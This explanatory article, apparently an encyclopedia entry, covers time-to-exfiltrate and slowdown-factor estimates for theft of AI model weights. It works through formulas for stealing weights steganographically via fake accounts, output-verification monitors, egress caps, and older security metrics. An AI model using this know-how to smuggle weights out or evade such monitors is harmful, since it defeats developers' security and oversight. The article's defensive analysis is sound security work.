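# Time to Exfiltrate and Slowdown Factors: Measuring How Well AI Model Weights Are Protected

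## What model weights are and how long they take to steal

Time to exfiltrate is an estimate of how long an attacker who already controls an AI developer's servers would need to send out a usable copy of a model. Exfiltrating data means moving it out of a protected system without permission. Here the data is the model's weights, a file of learned numbers so large that sending it over a network may take hours, days or years. A slowdown factor measures how many times longer the theft takes once the defender adds a protection. With a factor of 200, a theft that took one day takes 200 days. Security researchers and AI developers have used such estimates since about 2024, as training costs rose and the leading models became worth stealing for states as well as competitors.

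### Weights, servers and tokens

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, does simple arithmetic with an enormous list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights, at great expense, until the model predicts text well, and after that they stay fixed. In a 2024 study of how to protect weights, RAND, an American research institute, defines them as the learnable parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run the model. A thief avoids both the cost of training and the developer's rules. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warns in *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) that stolen weights could let people use the models without the safeguards around the public service.

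The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes. Uncompressed weights commonly take 16 bits (two bytes) each, so a model with 500 billion weights fills one terabyte (a trillion bytes). Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, put the largest models at trillions of parameters, which means several terabytes at 16 bits each. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* already described Claude's weights as a "terabyte-sized file" when Anthropic had about 300 employees.

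A developer serves a model to the public by loading its weights onto inference servers, which produce the model's answers. The servers process text as tokens, which The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* compares to word fragments or syllables. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the server picks one at random according to these probabilities. Sixteen bits are enough to number a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, so a token is about two bytes and a 500-token answer is about one kilobyte. A one-terabyte model is therefore as large as about a billion such answers.

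### Why a large file is a different kind of target

Karvonen points out that the weights can leave a data centre either on a hard drive that somebody carries out or over the internet connection. If physical security holds, only the connection remains, and time to exfiltrate measures how long the weights would take to leave that way.

Model weights take longer to steal than most other data an intruder might want because they are so large. Over a connection that sends out one terabyte a day, or about 11.6 megabytes a second, a 32-byte encryption key would take about three millionths of a second to steal, a ten-gigabyte archive of emails just under a quarter of an hour, and a terabyte of weights the whole day. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, concluded that a cap on uploads can't protect a password or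 a dissident's emails, but might prevent the theft of weights even after an attacker had completely taken over the inference servers.

Besides their size, model weights differ from data such as emails in how useful a partial copy is. A thief can use a single stolen email, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a partial copy of a model is worth far less than a complete one. The attacker therefore has to copy all the weights without being noticed. The defender also knows what the traffic should look like, because inference servers do only one job. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) counts this predictability as the defender's second advantage, along with the size of the weights.

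Rinberg and colleagues argue that attackers have an advantage because a developer can't close the connection without cutting off paying customers, whose answers often add up to hundreds of gigabytes a day. The large size of the weights also does not help if a thief has already copied an encrypted backup from a less guarded machine. The thief then only needs to get the decryption key out of the main servers, and the key is as small as a password. They list this among the routes their defence does not cover.

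A developer that inspects outgoing traffic would notice raw weights in it, because they look nothing like English. The attacker in these studies therefore hides the data inside answers that look ordinary, which is called steganography. In the textbook example, changing the last binary digit of each pixel in a picture leaves it looking the same, but a recipient who knows the rule can read a message from those digits. In text, the choice between two equally suitable words can encode part of the message. Hiding the data this way limits how much each answer can carry, because most of the answer must remain what an uncompromised server might have produced.

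### Where the clock starts

All of these estimates assume that the attacker has already compromised the servers. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the weights unencrypted, and they leave how the attacker broke in outside their scope. Rinberg and colleagues go slightly further and assume that the attacker can rewrite every message the inference server sends. The assumption deliberately favors the attacker, because a delay that holds against someone in full control of the server holds however they got in.

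It also means that time to exfiltrate measures only the last stage of a theft, the extraction itself. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, which cover everything from an intruder's first entry, through movement inside the network, to the final extraction. Breaking in may take a capable group a week or a year, or may never succeed, but none of this affects the measurement. A developer could have an excellent time to exfiltrate and almost no defense against break-ins, or the reverse.

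The time to exfiltrate ends when a usable copy of the weights is outside. It doesn't include any time the thief then needs to restore the model to working order. The measure also leaves out some kinds of theft. Brown and colleagues exclude theft by an employee with a USB stick, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude signals that an attacker might send through the timing of messages. Both also exclude distillation, in which an outsider asks the model many questions and trains another model to imitate the answers, without moving the original weights.

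### One terabyte, one day

In the simplest case, time to exfiltrate is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave. Rinberg and colleagues take a model of 1 TB and outgoing traffic of 1 TB a day, and arrive at about one day. (They write the traffic as "1000Gb", which has to mean gigabytes. A thousand gigabits is an eighth as much, and the theft would take eight days.)

One terabyte a day was a fair guess for a large provider's text output when these studies began. In February 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which is 600 gigabytes at six bytes per word, including the space. Traffic has grown a great deal since. Google's models processed over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in 2025, according to The Decoder, and over 3.2 quadrillion in 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest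 upgrade to Search ever*. These totals include tokens that the models read as well as tokens that they write, and The Decoder warns that they reflect computing effort more than real use. If one token in ten went out to a user, at two bytes each, the 2026 figure would come to about 21 terabytes of text a day. That would cover all of Google's models and data centres, so it can't serve as a baseline for a single model, but it suggests that one terabyte a day is no longer a cautious figure for the largest services.

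The one-day result is also a worst case because it requires the attacker to fill the entire connection with weights, so every customer would receive gibberish or nothing for 24 hours. Redwood Research argued that an attacker could probably use only a small part of the outgoing bits. Faking a huge volume of customer traffic for a long period would be hard even for someone with deep access to the systems. Hiding data in answers to real customers would also be hard, because customers read the answers and complain when they are odd.

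### A formula for a patient attacker

Brown and colleagues turn these two limits into numbers. Their attacker opens fake accounts with the developer's public service, uses them much as an ordinary customer would, and receives the weights piece by piece inside the answers. The time this takes, in days, is

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

where

- M is the size of the model in bits, before any compression;
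- c is the compression ratio, the compressed size divided by the original size;
- E is the amount of data that the service sends to one user in a day, in bits;
- N is the number of accounts that the attacker controls and uses each day;
- s is the steganography ratio, the share of the bits in an answer that can carry hidden data.

The numerator is the amount of data to move, and the denominator is the amount that moves in a day. The compression term, c, must be a fraction such as 1/32, which is the value in the paper's table of inputs. The paper describes c as the "multiplicative reduction in model size", which could be misread as a whole number such as 32. Entering 32 would make compression increase the calculated time instead of reducing it.

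The inputs are for an attack on a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Brown and colleagues assume it has 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, so M is 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 terabytes. They also assume that it has 100 million daily users and that the attacker can control up to 0.2% of them before the pattern becomes obvious, so N is 200,000. They set s to 0.1.

For a service that sends only text, "Time to Exfiltrate and Slowdown Factors" assumes that a user receives ten pages a day, at 500 words a page and six characters a word including the space. With eight bits to a character, E is 10 × 500 × 6 × 8 = 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes. The attacker's 200,000 accounts together receive 4.8 × 10^10 bits a day, and a tenth of that, 4.8 × 10^9 bits or about 600 megabytes, can be stolen weights. At that rate, stealing all 2.88 × 10^13 bits of the weights takes 6,000 days, a little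 over 16 years. If the attacker first compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size, which the paper treats as extreme, the time falls to 188 days.

Other kinds of output are much bulkier. One generated image a day adds 12 million bits, fifty times as much as all the text. Half an hour of speech adds about 230 million bits and half an hour of video nine billion. With everything else unchanged, the formula gives these times:

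| What the average user receives | Bits per user per day (E) | Hidden data leaving per day | Time without compression | Time with c = 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 240,000 | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 12,240,000 | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 242,640,000 | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 9,242,640,000 | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

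Compression shortens the time in every row by a factor of 32, while going from text alone to the full set of media shortens it by a factor of about 38,500. The developer's choice of products therefore matters far more here than the attacker's skill at compression. The times in the lower rows also depend on how the developer connects its machines, because many services use separate modules to produce speech or pictures. If the server that holds the language model passes only text to a speech module on another machine, the text-only time in the first row applies to an attacker on that server, even though customers receive audio. Brown and colleagues make this point and propose strict limits on transfers between internal machines.

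In the simplest case, the attacker controls the traffic of all 100 million users and fills every bit of it, so s is 1 and the text-only time falls from 6,000 days to 1.2. The time is 5,000 times longer in the 6,000-day case because the attacker controls only one user in 500 and can use only one bit in ten.

### Which inputs are measurements and which are guesses

Brown and colleagues call their inputs order-of-magnitude estimates, and the label fits some of them better than others.

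The steganography ratio is based on a 2020 study by Kang, Wu and Zhang, which hid up to five bits in each word of machine-generated text. A five-letter word takes 40 bits to store, so the hidden share is roughly a tenth. The study measured how much data a hiding method can fit into text, which is only weak evidence of how much would get past a particular developer's checks. The paper uses the same ratio for images, sound and video for simplicity, but notes that these media may hide more. If they do, the times in the lower rows are too long.

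The data rates for media are also reliable, since 128 kilobits a second for an MP3 file and five megabits a second for high-definition video are typical engineering values. But how many minutes a day an average user will want is a guess, and Brown and colleagues present the video case as a hypothetical future service.

The paper assumes that each user receives 5,000 words of text a day, but the figure it cites in support, Altman's 100 billion words a day, comes to 1,000 words for each of 100 million users. With 1,000 words, the text-only time would be 30,000 days instead of 6,000. If 5,000 is too high, the error is a cautious one because it makes theft look faster, and growth in traffic since 2024 may have closed some of the gap. The calculation also assumes that all users receive the same amount. This could make theft look slower than it would be, because an attacker decides how much the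 fake accounts request. If those accounts behaved like heavy users and requested ten times the average, the time would fall from 6,000 days to 600.

M is an assumption, since OpenAI did not disclose the model's size in its technical report. The 16 bits per weight are uncertain too. Brown and colleagues, citing RAND's study, note that developers commonly serve models in a form two or even four times smaller. Stealing such a model would take 3,000 or 1,500 days instead of 6,000, even if the attacker did not compress it further.

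N is the weakest input. The user count of 100 million is a round number, and the paper gives no evidence that a developer would overlook fake accounts up to 0.2% of the total and catch them beyond that. In the text-only case, theft would take 60,000 days if the developer caught them at 0.02%, and 600 days if it overlooked up to 2%. But the paper treats both N and s as upper limits, so each time in the table is the shortest that its other assumptions allow.

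The formula only multiplies and divides, so errors in its inputs multiply too. If E, N and s could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which is modest for guesses of this kind, the text-only time could be anywhere from 222 days to about 440 years. The table is a good guide to which inputs matter and by how much, but a very loose forecast for any real company. Brown and colleagues then combine T with an assumed daily chance of detection, so that result is also uncertain.

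### The slowdown factor and its baseline

A slowdown factor is the time to exfiltrate with a defence divided by the time without it. Both times are in days, so the factor has no unit.

If a defence changes only s, the share of each answer that can carry hidden data, then M, c, E and N cancel out and the slowdown factor is the old s divided by the new one. Researchers can therefore measure it without knowing the size of a company's model or how many customers it has, which companies rarely disclose. Rinberg and colleagues took their measurements on openly available models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. Their defence re-runs a sample of the server's answers on a trusted machine to check whether they match. On one of the models, it limited an attacker to less than 0.5% of the information that the text could otherwise carry, which is the source of the 200-fold slowdown they report (1 / 0.005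 = 200).

A slowdown factor doesn't show how long it would take to steal the weights, which is what a defender most needs to know. Using times from the table, a developer who starts at 7 minutes and installs a defence with a slowdown factor of 500 has about 58 hours before the weights are gone. A developer who starts at 188 days has just over a year with a factor of only 2. The slowdown factor alone therefore can't show whether a model is safe. Depending on the starting time, a factor of 200 could mean an extra day or several thousand years.

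Rinberg and colleagues state a simple baseline of 1 TB exfiltrated at 1 TB a day, and the time rises from one day to more than 200. Their discussion starts from two days instead and arrives at more than a year. The factor of 200 can mislead if someone takes it out of that setting and applies it to a different starting time. For example, it would turn the 6,000 days of the text-only case into 1.2 million days, or nearly 3,300 years.

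That multiplication counts part of the slowdown twice. The factor of 200 is relative to an attacker who uses the full capacity of the text, about 16 bits per token, while the 6,000 days assume an attacker who already hides only five bits per word. The defence caps leakage at 0.5% of 16 bits, or 0.08 bits per token, which is about 0.1 bits per word at the usual rate of four tokens to three words. Reducing leakage from five bits per word to 0.1 slows the second attacker by a factor of about 50, rather than 200.

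## Effort and time as measures of security before AI

Long before AI model weights needed protection, security engineers measured security by the effort and time an attacker would need to break a system, because nobody can prove that a system is unbreakable. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that a secure computer has to prevent all unauthorized use, so its designers would have to show that they had thought of every possible threat. Testers at the time had tried to break into many general-purpose systems and had succeeded with all of them. Defenders can still ask how much effort and time a break would take, and whether the likely attackers have the resources for it.

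### Work factor and cost to break

Saltzer and Schroeder used the term work factor for the effort needed to get around a protection, and advised designers to compare it with the attacker's resources. In their example, a four-letter password has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. A person who types one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all. A computer that makes a million guesses a second, which they thought possible in industrial or military spying, would need less than half a second. The password's work factor therefore depends on who is guessing and how fast.

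The calculation is easy because guessing is the only attack it considers. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that no such calculation is possible for many protections. If trying every possibility can't defeat a mechanism, the attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail or search for a programming mistake, and it is very hard to estimate how long either will take.

Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, proposed using a market to estimate a system's cost to break. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines this as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in the system. Suppose a company pays $10,000 for a working attack on a rival's product. A criminal could have bought the same attack for the same price, so the product's cost to break is at most $10,000. If the company also offers $10,000 for every flaw in its own product, and repairs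 each one until the reports stop, it can claim that its own product's cost to break is at least $10,000.

This approach followed cryptography, where researchers already priced attacks by the cheapest equipment and the best known method. A price can also be compared with what the thief would gain. Schechter reasoned that a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, provided that the thief can't reuse the same break ten times. Ozment (2004) recast the scheme as an auction and described some fundamental problems with it. The design also limits what a reward can measure, because it shows only what it costs to attract people who would sell to the company and reveals little about a state that never sells what it finds.

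### From effort to time

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, came to the problem from reliability engineering, which measures the chance that a machine will run for a given time without failing. They wanted something similar for security. The US government's "Orange Book" ranked computers by the safeguards that went into them, but a higher rank didn't show that a system would hold out better in use. (RAND's security levels for AI developers refer instead to the strongest attacker that a system is likely to stop.) Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with E, the effort that an attacker spends before the next breach, and described a system's security by

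R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. Effort covers money, skill and preparation as well as hours.

Littlewood and colleagues gave several reasons why time as the system's owner measures it is usually the wrong measure. A system that nobody attacks is never breached, however weak it is. An attacker can practise for months on a different machine, so the owner sees only the last few minutes of the work. The success of a bribe depends on its size and hardly at all on how long it takes. Someone who plants a flaw during development does nearly all the work before the system is running. An owner who wants an answer in years therefore needs to know both how much effort a breach takes and how quickly attackers will put in that effort. Littlewood and colleagues considered the second quantity hard to find out, and restricted themselves to the first.

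Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory converted effort into time anyway, by assuming that attackers spend it at a steady rate. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, defined time to compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain some level of control over one component of a system. Their estimate is an average over three situations:

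T = t1 × P1 + t2 × (1 − P1) × (1 − u) + t3 × u × (1 − P1)

where

- P1 is the chance that the attacker already has a tool for one of the component's known flaws, and t1 is the time the attack then takes, one day;
- t2 is the time needed to find or write a tool for a known flaw, at 5.8 days per attempt;
- u is the chance that the attacker can't use any of the known flaws, and t3 is the time until a new, usable flaw turns up.

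For an expert facing a component with 19 known flaws, P1 is 1 − e^(−19 × 450 / 9,447), or 0.60. Here 450 is the number of tools the expert has ready, and 9,447 is the number of flaws in a public database. In the model, an expert can use any known flaw, so u is zero and T = 1 × 0.60 + 5.8 × 0.40 = 2.9 days. With 11 known flaws, T is 3.8 days.

Those two counts come from an industrial control system that the team examined before and after a security upgrade. The upgrade reduced the serious flaws that a scanner could find from 154 to 21, a fall of 86%. But the easiest route into the system ran through a single component, where the count fell only from 19 to 11. Against an expert, the upgrade was therefore worth a slowdown factor of 1.3. Removing every known flaw would have raised the time to 21 days, a factor of about 7. (McQueen and colleagues give the range of improvement as 13% to 30%, although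 their own figures for a novice, 55.5 days before and 79.1 after, show 43%.)

The result is a good warning against counting repairs, but there is little reason to trust the number of days. McQueen and colleagues set t1 to one working day "somewhat arbitrarily", assumed how many tools each type of attacker would have, and had one expert judge which of 20 sample flaws a beginner could exploit. They say they had not validated the estimates. Nevertheless, *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) counted the measure among the most successful of its kind, and attributed its success to its combination of simplicity and expressiveness.

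### Minutes on a safe

The security of a safe is easier to measure, because a laboratory can attack the safe and time how long it resists. Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), an American standard better known as UL 687, defines classes such as TL-15 and TL-30. TL stands for tool, and the number is how many minutes the safe must resist.

These are minutes of net working time, counted only while a tool is touching the safe, as the retailer Safe and Vault Store explains. A real burglary takes much longer because the burglars also change tools and stop to listen. Two testers carry out the attack, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. *Safe Burglary Ratings Explained* lists what they may use for TL-15: common hand tools, picking tools, portable electric tools, grinding points, carbide drills and devices that apply pressure. They succeed if they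 open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*.

A safe's burglary rating covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried. The standard's scope, reproduced in KL Security's *UL 687 Burglary Safe*, limits the plain TL-15 and TL-30 tests to the door and front face. Protection for the back and sides requires a class ending in X6, and protection against cutting torches or explosives requires a TRTL or TXTL rating. Similarly, estimates of time to exfiltrate cover only theft over the network.

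A fifteen-minute rating would be almost worthless for a safe that nobody watches, because a burglar has about 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning. The rating helps only if the owner also has an alarm and somebody who will respond to it. A US military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, gives a similar rule for whole buildings: after a sensor first detects an intruder, the barriers and the walk between them should delay the intruder for as long as the guards need to respond.

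### Protection, detection and response

Winn Schwartau, an American writer on information security, applied this reasoning to computer networks in 1999. Schwartau's rule for a secure system is

P > D + R

where P is how long the protection holds, D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is how long the defender then takes to stop it. In Schwartau's example of a jewellery shop, the window breaks at once, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers count on two minutes before the police arrive. The shop is exposed for 121 seconds, and its owner has to ask how much a gang can carry off in that time.

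In an article for Times Higher Education, Schwartau called a computer network's protection (P) "unmeasurable", and elsewhere he advised defenders to set it to zero and work on detection and response. With P set to zero, a company that detects an intruder in ten seconds and needs nine minutes to alert someone, get them to a computer and fix the problem is exposed for nine minutes and ten seconds. This is a cautious way to plan, but it cannot account for a slowdown factor, which works entirely by raising P.

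Records of real break-ins suggest that P is usually too short. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, built a mathematical model of Schwartau's rule and searched a public database of 5,856 incidents for realistic values. Of the 1,795 cases that involved hacking or malicious software, 150 had an exact time to discovery, and the average was 198 days. Only five had an exact time to exfiltration, which ranged from two days to two months. Four of those five also had an exact time to discovery, and in all four, discovery took longer than exfiltration. For example, one victim lost data after two weeks and found out after a month.

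Five cases are too few for a general conclusion. In addition, the database measures the time from the first break-in until the first data leaves, not the time to exfiltrate a model. This includes the days an intruder spends looking around but leaves out the rest of the transfer. If a model took 200 days to send, the measured time would end on the first of those days.

### Why only delay after detection counts

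Planners at nuclear sites have used a more exact version of the rule since the 1970s. Sandia Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a method called EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption). Bennett (1977) described it as simple enough for a hand-held calculator. The user divides an intruder's path into steps and enters the average time for each one, the chance that each sensor detects the intruder, and the guards' response time. EASI then calculates the probability that the guards arrive before the intruder finishes.

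Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, work through an example in which a saboteur wants to reach a vital component. The guards need four minutes to respond, and an alarm has a 90% chance of reaching them.

| Step | Minutes | Minutes left when it starts | Sensor at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the fence | 2.0 | 10.6 | None |
| Cross the first half of the open ground | 1.0 | 8.6 | None |
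| Cross the second half | 1.0 | 7.6 | Camera, detects 30% |
| Break through the outer door | 3.0 | 6.6 | None |
| Walk to the inner door | 0.5 | 3.6 | Door sensor, detects 97% |
| Break through the inner door | 3.0 | 3.1 | None |
| Reach the component | 0.1 | 0.1 | Door sensor, detects 97% |

The whole path takes 10.6 minutes, more than twice the four minutes the guards need, but the site is less safe than that suggests. Only the camera leaves the guards enough time, and the chance that it detects the saboteur and the alarm gets through is just 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The sensor on the outer door almost always works, but it leaves them only 3.6 minutes.

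The guards may still arrive in time, because all these times vary. EASI approximates their chance as x / (1 + x), where x = e^(1.7 × m / s), m is the average time to spare and s is its standard deviation. For the outer door, m is −0.4 minutes and s is 0.355, so the guards arrive in time in about 13% of cases. After allowing for missed detections and lost alarms, the chance is 0.112. The sensor on the inner door leaves six seconds and adds nothing to the chance of interruption. The overall chance of interrupting the saboteur is therefore 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.112 = 0.35.

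Bennett and Sasser then improved the camera and the response time, one at a time. The same formula also shows what extra delay would achieve, depending on where the site adds it:

| Change | Chance of interrupting the saboteur |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Ten more minutes to get through the fence | 35% |
| One more minute to get through the inner door | 87% |
| Camera detects 80% instead of 30% | 75% |
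| Guards need two minutes instead of four | 91% |

Delaying an intruder for one minute at the inner door is much more useful than delaying them for ten minutes at the fence, where the delay doesn't help because no guard is on the way yet. The minute at the door gives guards enough time to respond to an alarm that would otherwise have come slightly too late.

Sandia's teaching material for the International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) defines the critical detection point as the last sensor that leaves the guards enough time to respond. A simplified version of EASI treats all times as fixed and ignores everything after that point, so only the camera would count here. The course also separates interrupting an intruder from defeating one, because guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight. Planners multiply the two probabilities and judge the whole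 site by its weakest path. "Delay after detection" remains one of the principles in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025).

For model weights, this means that a long time to exfiltrate helps only once somebody notices the transfer. If it takes 200 days and the developer discovers it on day 190, only ten days remain to respond. Late detection is also less useful for weights than for some other secrets. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a tactical plan, which an army can replace once it knows that the enemy has read it, but a developer can't make a stolen model stop working.

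Interrupting a transfer does not recover the data that has already left. Littlewood and colleagues noticed that an attacker who has ruled out most possible passwords hasn't broken in yet, but could sell the list of failed guesses to someone who would then need much less effort. Similarly, a thief who has nine tenths of a model when the developer cuts the connection needs only the last tenth from a later attempt, as long as the developer is still using the same weights.

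### The case against security metrics

Many researchers doubt that numbers like these mean much. Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, reviewed much of the work from 1981 to 2008 on measuring security, including methods from economics and reliability theory. The survey found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear", because it was uncertain which results held for systems in use. The Idaho model fits this description well because, although its arithmetic is sound, nobody had checked whether an expert really needs 2.9 days.

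Littlewood and colleagues had already explained why such checks are difficult. Reliability engineers can often assume that a machine's operating conditions will stay much the same from year to year. Attackers, however, learn, give up on methods that fail, and invent attacks that neither they nor the owner had imagined, so past attacks may be a poor guide to the next one. The owner may also miss some breaches, which makes the system's record look better than it is. Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with systems that need only modest security, since these suffer enough breaches to study. Model weights that are worth stealing for a state need much stronger security, and their owners hope to have no breaches to study.

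Even physical security is less exact than its tables suggest. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson of Sandia observed that analysts have traditionally added up the times for an intruder's tasks with little regard to uncertainty. In the saboteur example, an error of half a minute in the time for one door would change the result completely. Accurate figures don't guarantee good decisions either. Verendel's *Some Problems in Quantified Security* cited experiments in which people did not always treat numerical information rationally, and examined how this might distort two kinds of security decision.

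One reply is that the critics set the bar too high. Shostack + Friends' *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis* objected that Verendel's survey tested whether numbers can represent security "correctly", which is far too broad. Nobody could represent health correctly in numbers either, but many aspects of health are useful to measure. The post added that plenty of useful things are not correct. Verendel concluded in the thesis that there was room for improvement. The reply is convincing for a narrow quantity that someone can check, such as blood pressure or the minutes it takes to drill through a steel door, but much less so for a single figure that has to cover every way into a computer system.

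### Why weights are easier to measure than most assets

Time to exfiltrate is closer to the steel door. The developer knows the size of the file and can measure, or even choose, how much data leaves the servers each day. Dividing the file size by that daily amount gives the time needed to steal the file, just as dividing 456,976 passwords by the number of guesses per second gives the time needed to try them all. The developer can use the result as a value for P, which Schwartau had to set to zero. Zero is still nearly correct for something as small as an encryption key.

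Littlewood's objections to using time are also weaker here. An attacker can prepare for years on other machines, but the transfer itself has to happen on the developer's servers, during the time the developer is measuring. Effort still matters, because an attacker with more money can buy more fake accounts, and one with more skill can hide more data in each answer. Exact measurements of the developer's file and traffic are therefore not enough to show how well the weights are protected.

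Saltzer and Schroeder's warning also applies to time to exfiltrate. Dividing the model's size by the connection's speed gives a valid estimate only if the attacker has no faster way out than the connection the developer measured. If the software that limits traffic has a bug, the time to exfiltrate depends on how long the attacker takes to find it, which can't be estimated from the model's size.

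## Limits on how much data can leave the servers

An egress limit is a cap, set by the developer, on how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time. It treats all data alike, so it works even if nobody can tell stolen weights from legitimate model responses. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) observe in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have taken more than that over the network.

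### How a cap works

The developer first closes every way out except one. In a February 2024 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt imagines a data centre with thick concrete walls, a metal screen against radio signals, and a single entrance for people, electricity and cables. Guards search everyone who leaves. All outgoing data then passes through a few cables in one place.

A device on those cables counts the data and holds back anything above the cap. It must be separate from the inference servers, because an attacker who controls a server can rewrite all of its software, including any counter. Counting bytes is also much simpler than running an inference server, which leaves fewer places for a bug that would invalidate the calculated time. Greenblatt suggested splitting the light in the fibre-optic cable so that several independent monitors could each count the data. Some of them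 could use hardware from an unusual manufacturing process, in case a supplier had planted a flaw in the ordinary kind. The cable should also be too slow to carry the weights out quickly, so that the delay remains even if every monitor fails. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also relies on hardware to enforce the limit.

The cap can't be lower than the amount of data that customers need to receive, but the developer can reduce that amount. The servers don't need to send customers' questions back to them. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and most of it can stay on the servers. If a model writes several drafts, only the chosen one has to leave. The developer's own researchers may be among the heaviest users, since one automated test can involve a huge number of requests. Greenblatt would put them in an adjoining building,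 inside a second cap, so that most of their data never reaches the internet.

With a cap in place, the worst-case time to exfiltrate is

T = W / B

where W is the size of the weights and B is the cap per day. This is the same division as in the one-day example, except that the developer now sets the daily amount. The attacker's skill at hiding data doesn't appear in the formula, because it assumes that every outgoing bit is stolen.

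Without a cap, the only limit is the connection's capacity. A connection of 100 gigabits a second could carry 1 TB in 80 seconds, so a cap of 1 TB a day has a slowdown factor of about 1,080 against that baseline. Brown and colleagues call upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, and note that their estimates assume such limits. If a developer hasn't set any, theft could be far easier than they estimate.

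To support the cap, a developer can require every message leaving an inference server to correspond to an incoming request, as Rinberg and colleagues recommend in their 2025 paper on checking a model's outputs. An intruder then can't simply start sending data to an outside address. Someone outside has to keep requesting it, which gives the developer accounts to investigate.

### Greenblatt's argument

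A daily cap only delays a theft. Greenblatt asked whether a developer could keep a model's total output over its whole working life below the size of its weights, so that an attacker who took every outgoing bit would still not have a complete copy.

Greenblatt gave an economic argument that this is possible even for a popular service. If a company expected to run its best model on vastly more text than it had used in training, it would do better to spend more on training a better model. Greenblatt therefore expected a model to process at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps fewer than in training. According to the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a developer that wants the most capable model for its training budget uses about 20 training tokens per parameter.

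Suppose a model processes as many tokens in use as in training, and a tenth of them are output. It then generates two tokens per parameter. A token and an uncompressed parameter each take about two bytes, so the model's lifetime output is twice the size of its weights. At the top of Greenblatt's range, with a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, the output is 200 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt named this ratio as the main uncertainty in the proposal.

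The post also worked through an example for GPT-6, which was then at least two generations away. It took GPT-4's weights as 10^12 bytes after compression and assumed that each generation would have ten times as many parameters, which gives 10^14 bytes, or 100 TB, for GPT-6. For the output, it imagined GPT-6 writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the eight billion people on Earth, or 8 × 10^14 tokens. How these two numbers compare depends on how many bits each token needs on its way out:

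| Bits per token | Total output | Share of the 100 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (uncompressed) | 1,600 TB | 16 times the model |
| 1 | 100 TB | The whole model |
| 0.1 | 10 TB | A tenth of the model |

Greenblatt considered 0.1 bits per token plausible but optimistic. In an experiment for the post, Fabien Roger trained a small model to predict a larger one's answers and got below one bit per token, but the method seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. The larger model in that test always chose its most likely next token, which makes its text easier to predict than that of a normal chatbot, which chooses tokens partly at random.

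Greenblatt guessed there was about a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply ensure that nobody could extract the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. He guessed there was about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees. He made both guesses after 30 to 50 hours of thought, and experts had not reviewed the post. Later traffic figures affect the two claims very differently.

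### Traffic and model sizes since 2024

A rough estimate from early 2026 puts OpenAI's output at about 1 TB of text a day and the size of a leading model at about 1 TB, the same figures as in the one-day example. The output figure is scaled up from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. The estimate counts these as 500 GB, but at two bytes each they come to 2 TB. If half of them were output and OpenAI produced four times as much as OpenRouter, the result should have been 4 TB. But half is probably too high. A tenth is closer to OpenRouter's own pattern of use and gives 0.8 TB, so the original figure is about right. It may now be low, because OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, processed about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. If a tenth of those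 were output, they would come to 1.7 TB a day at two bytes each, before counting ChatGPT.

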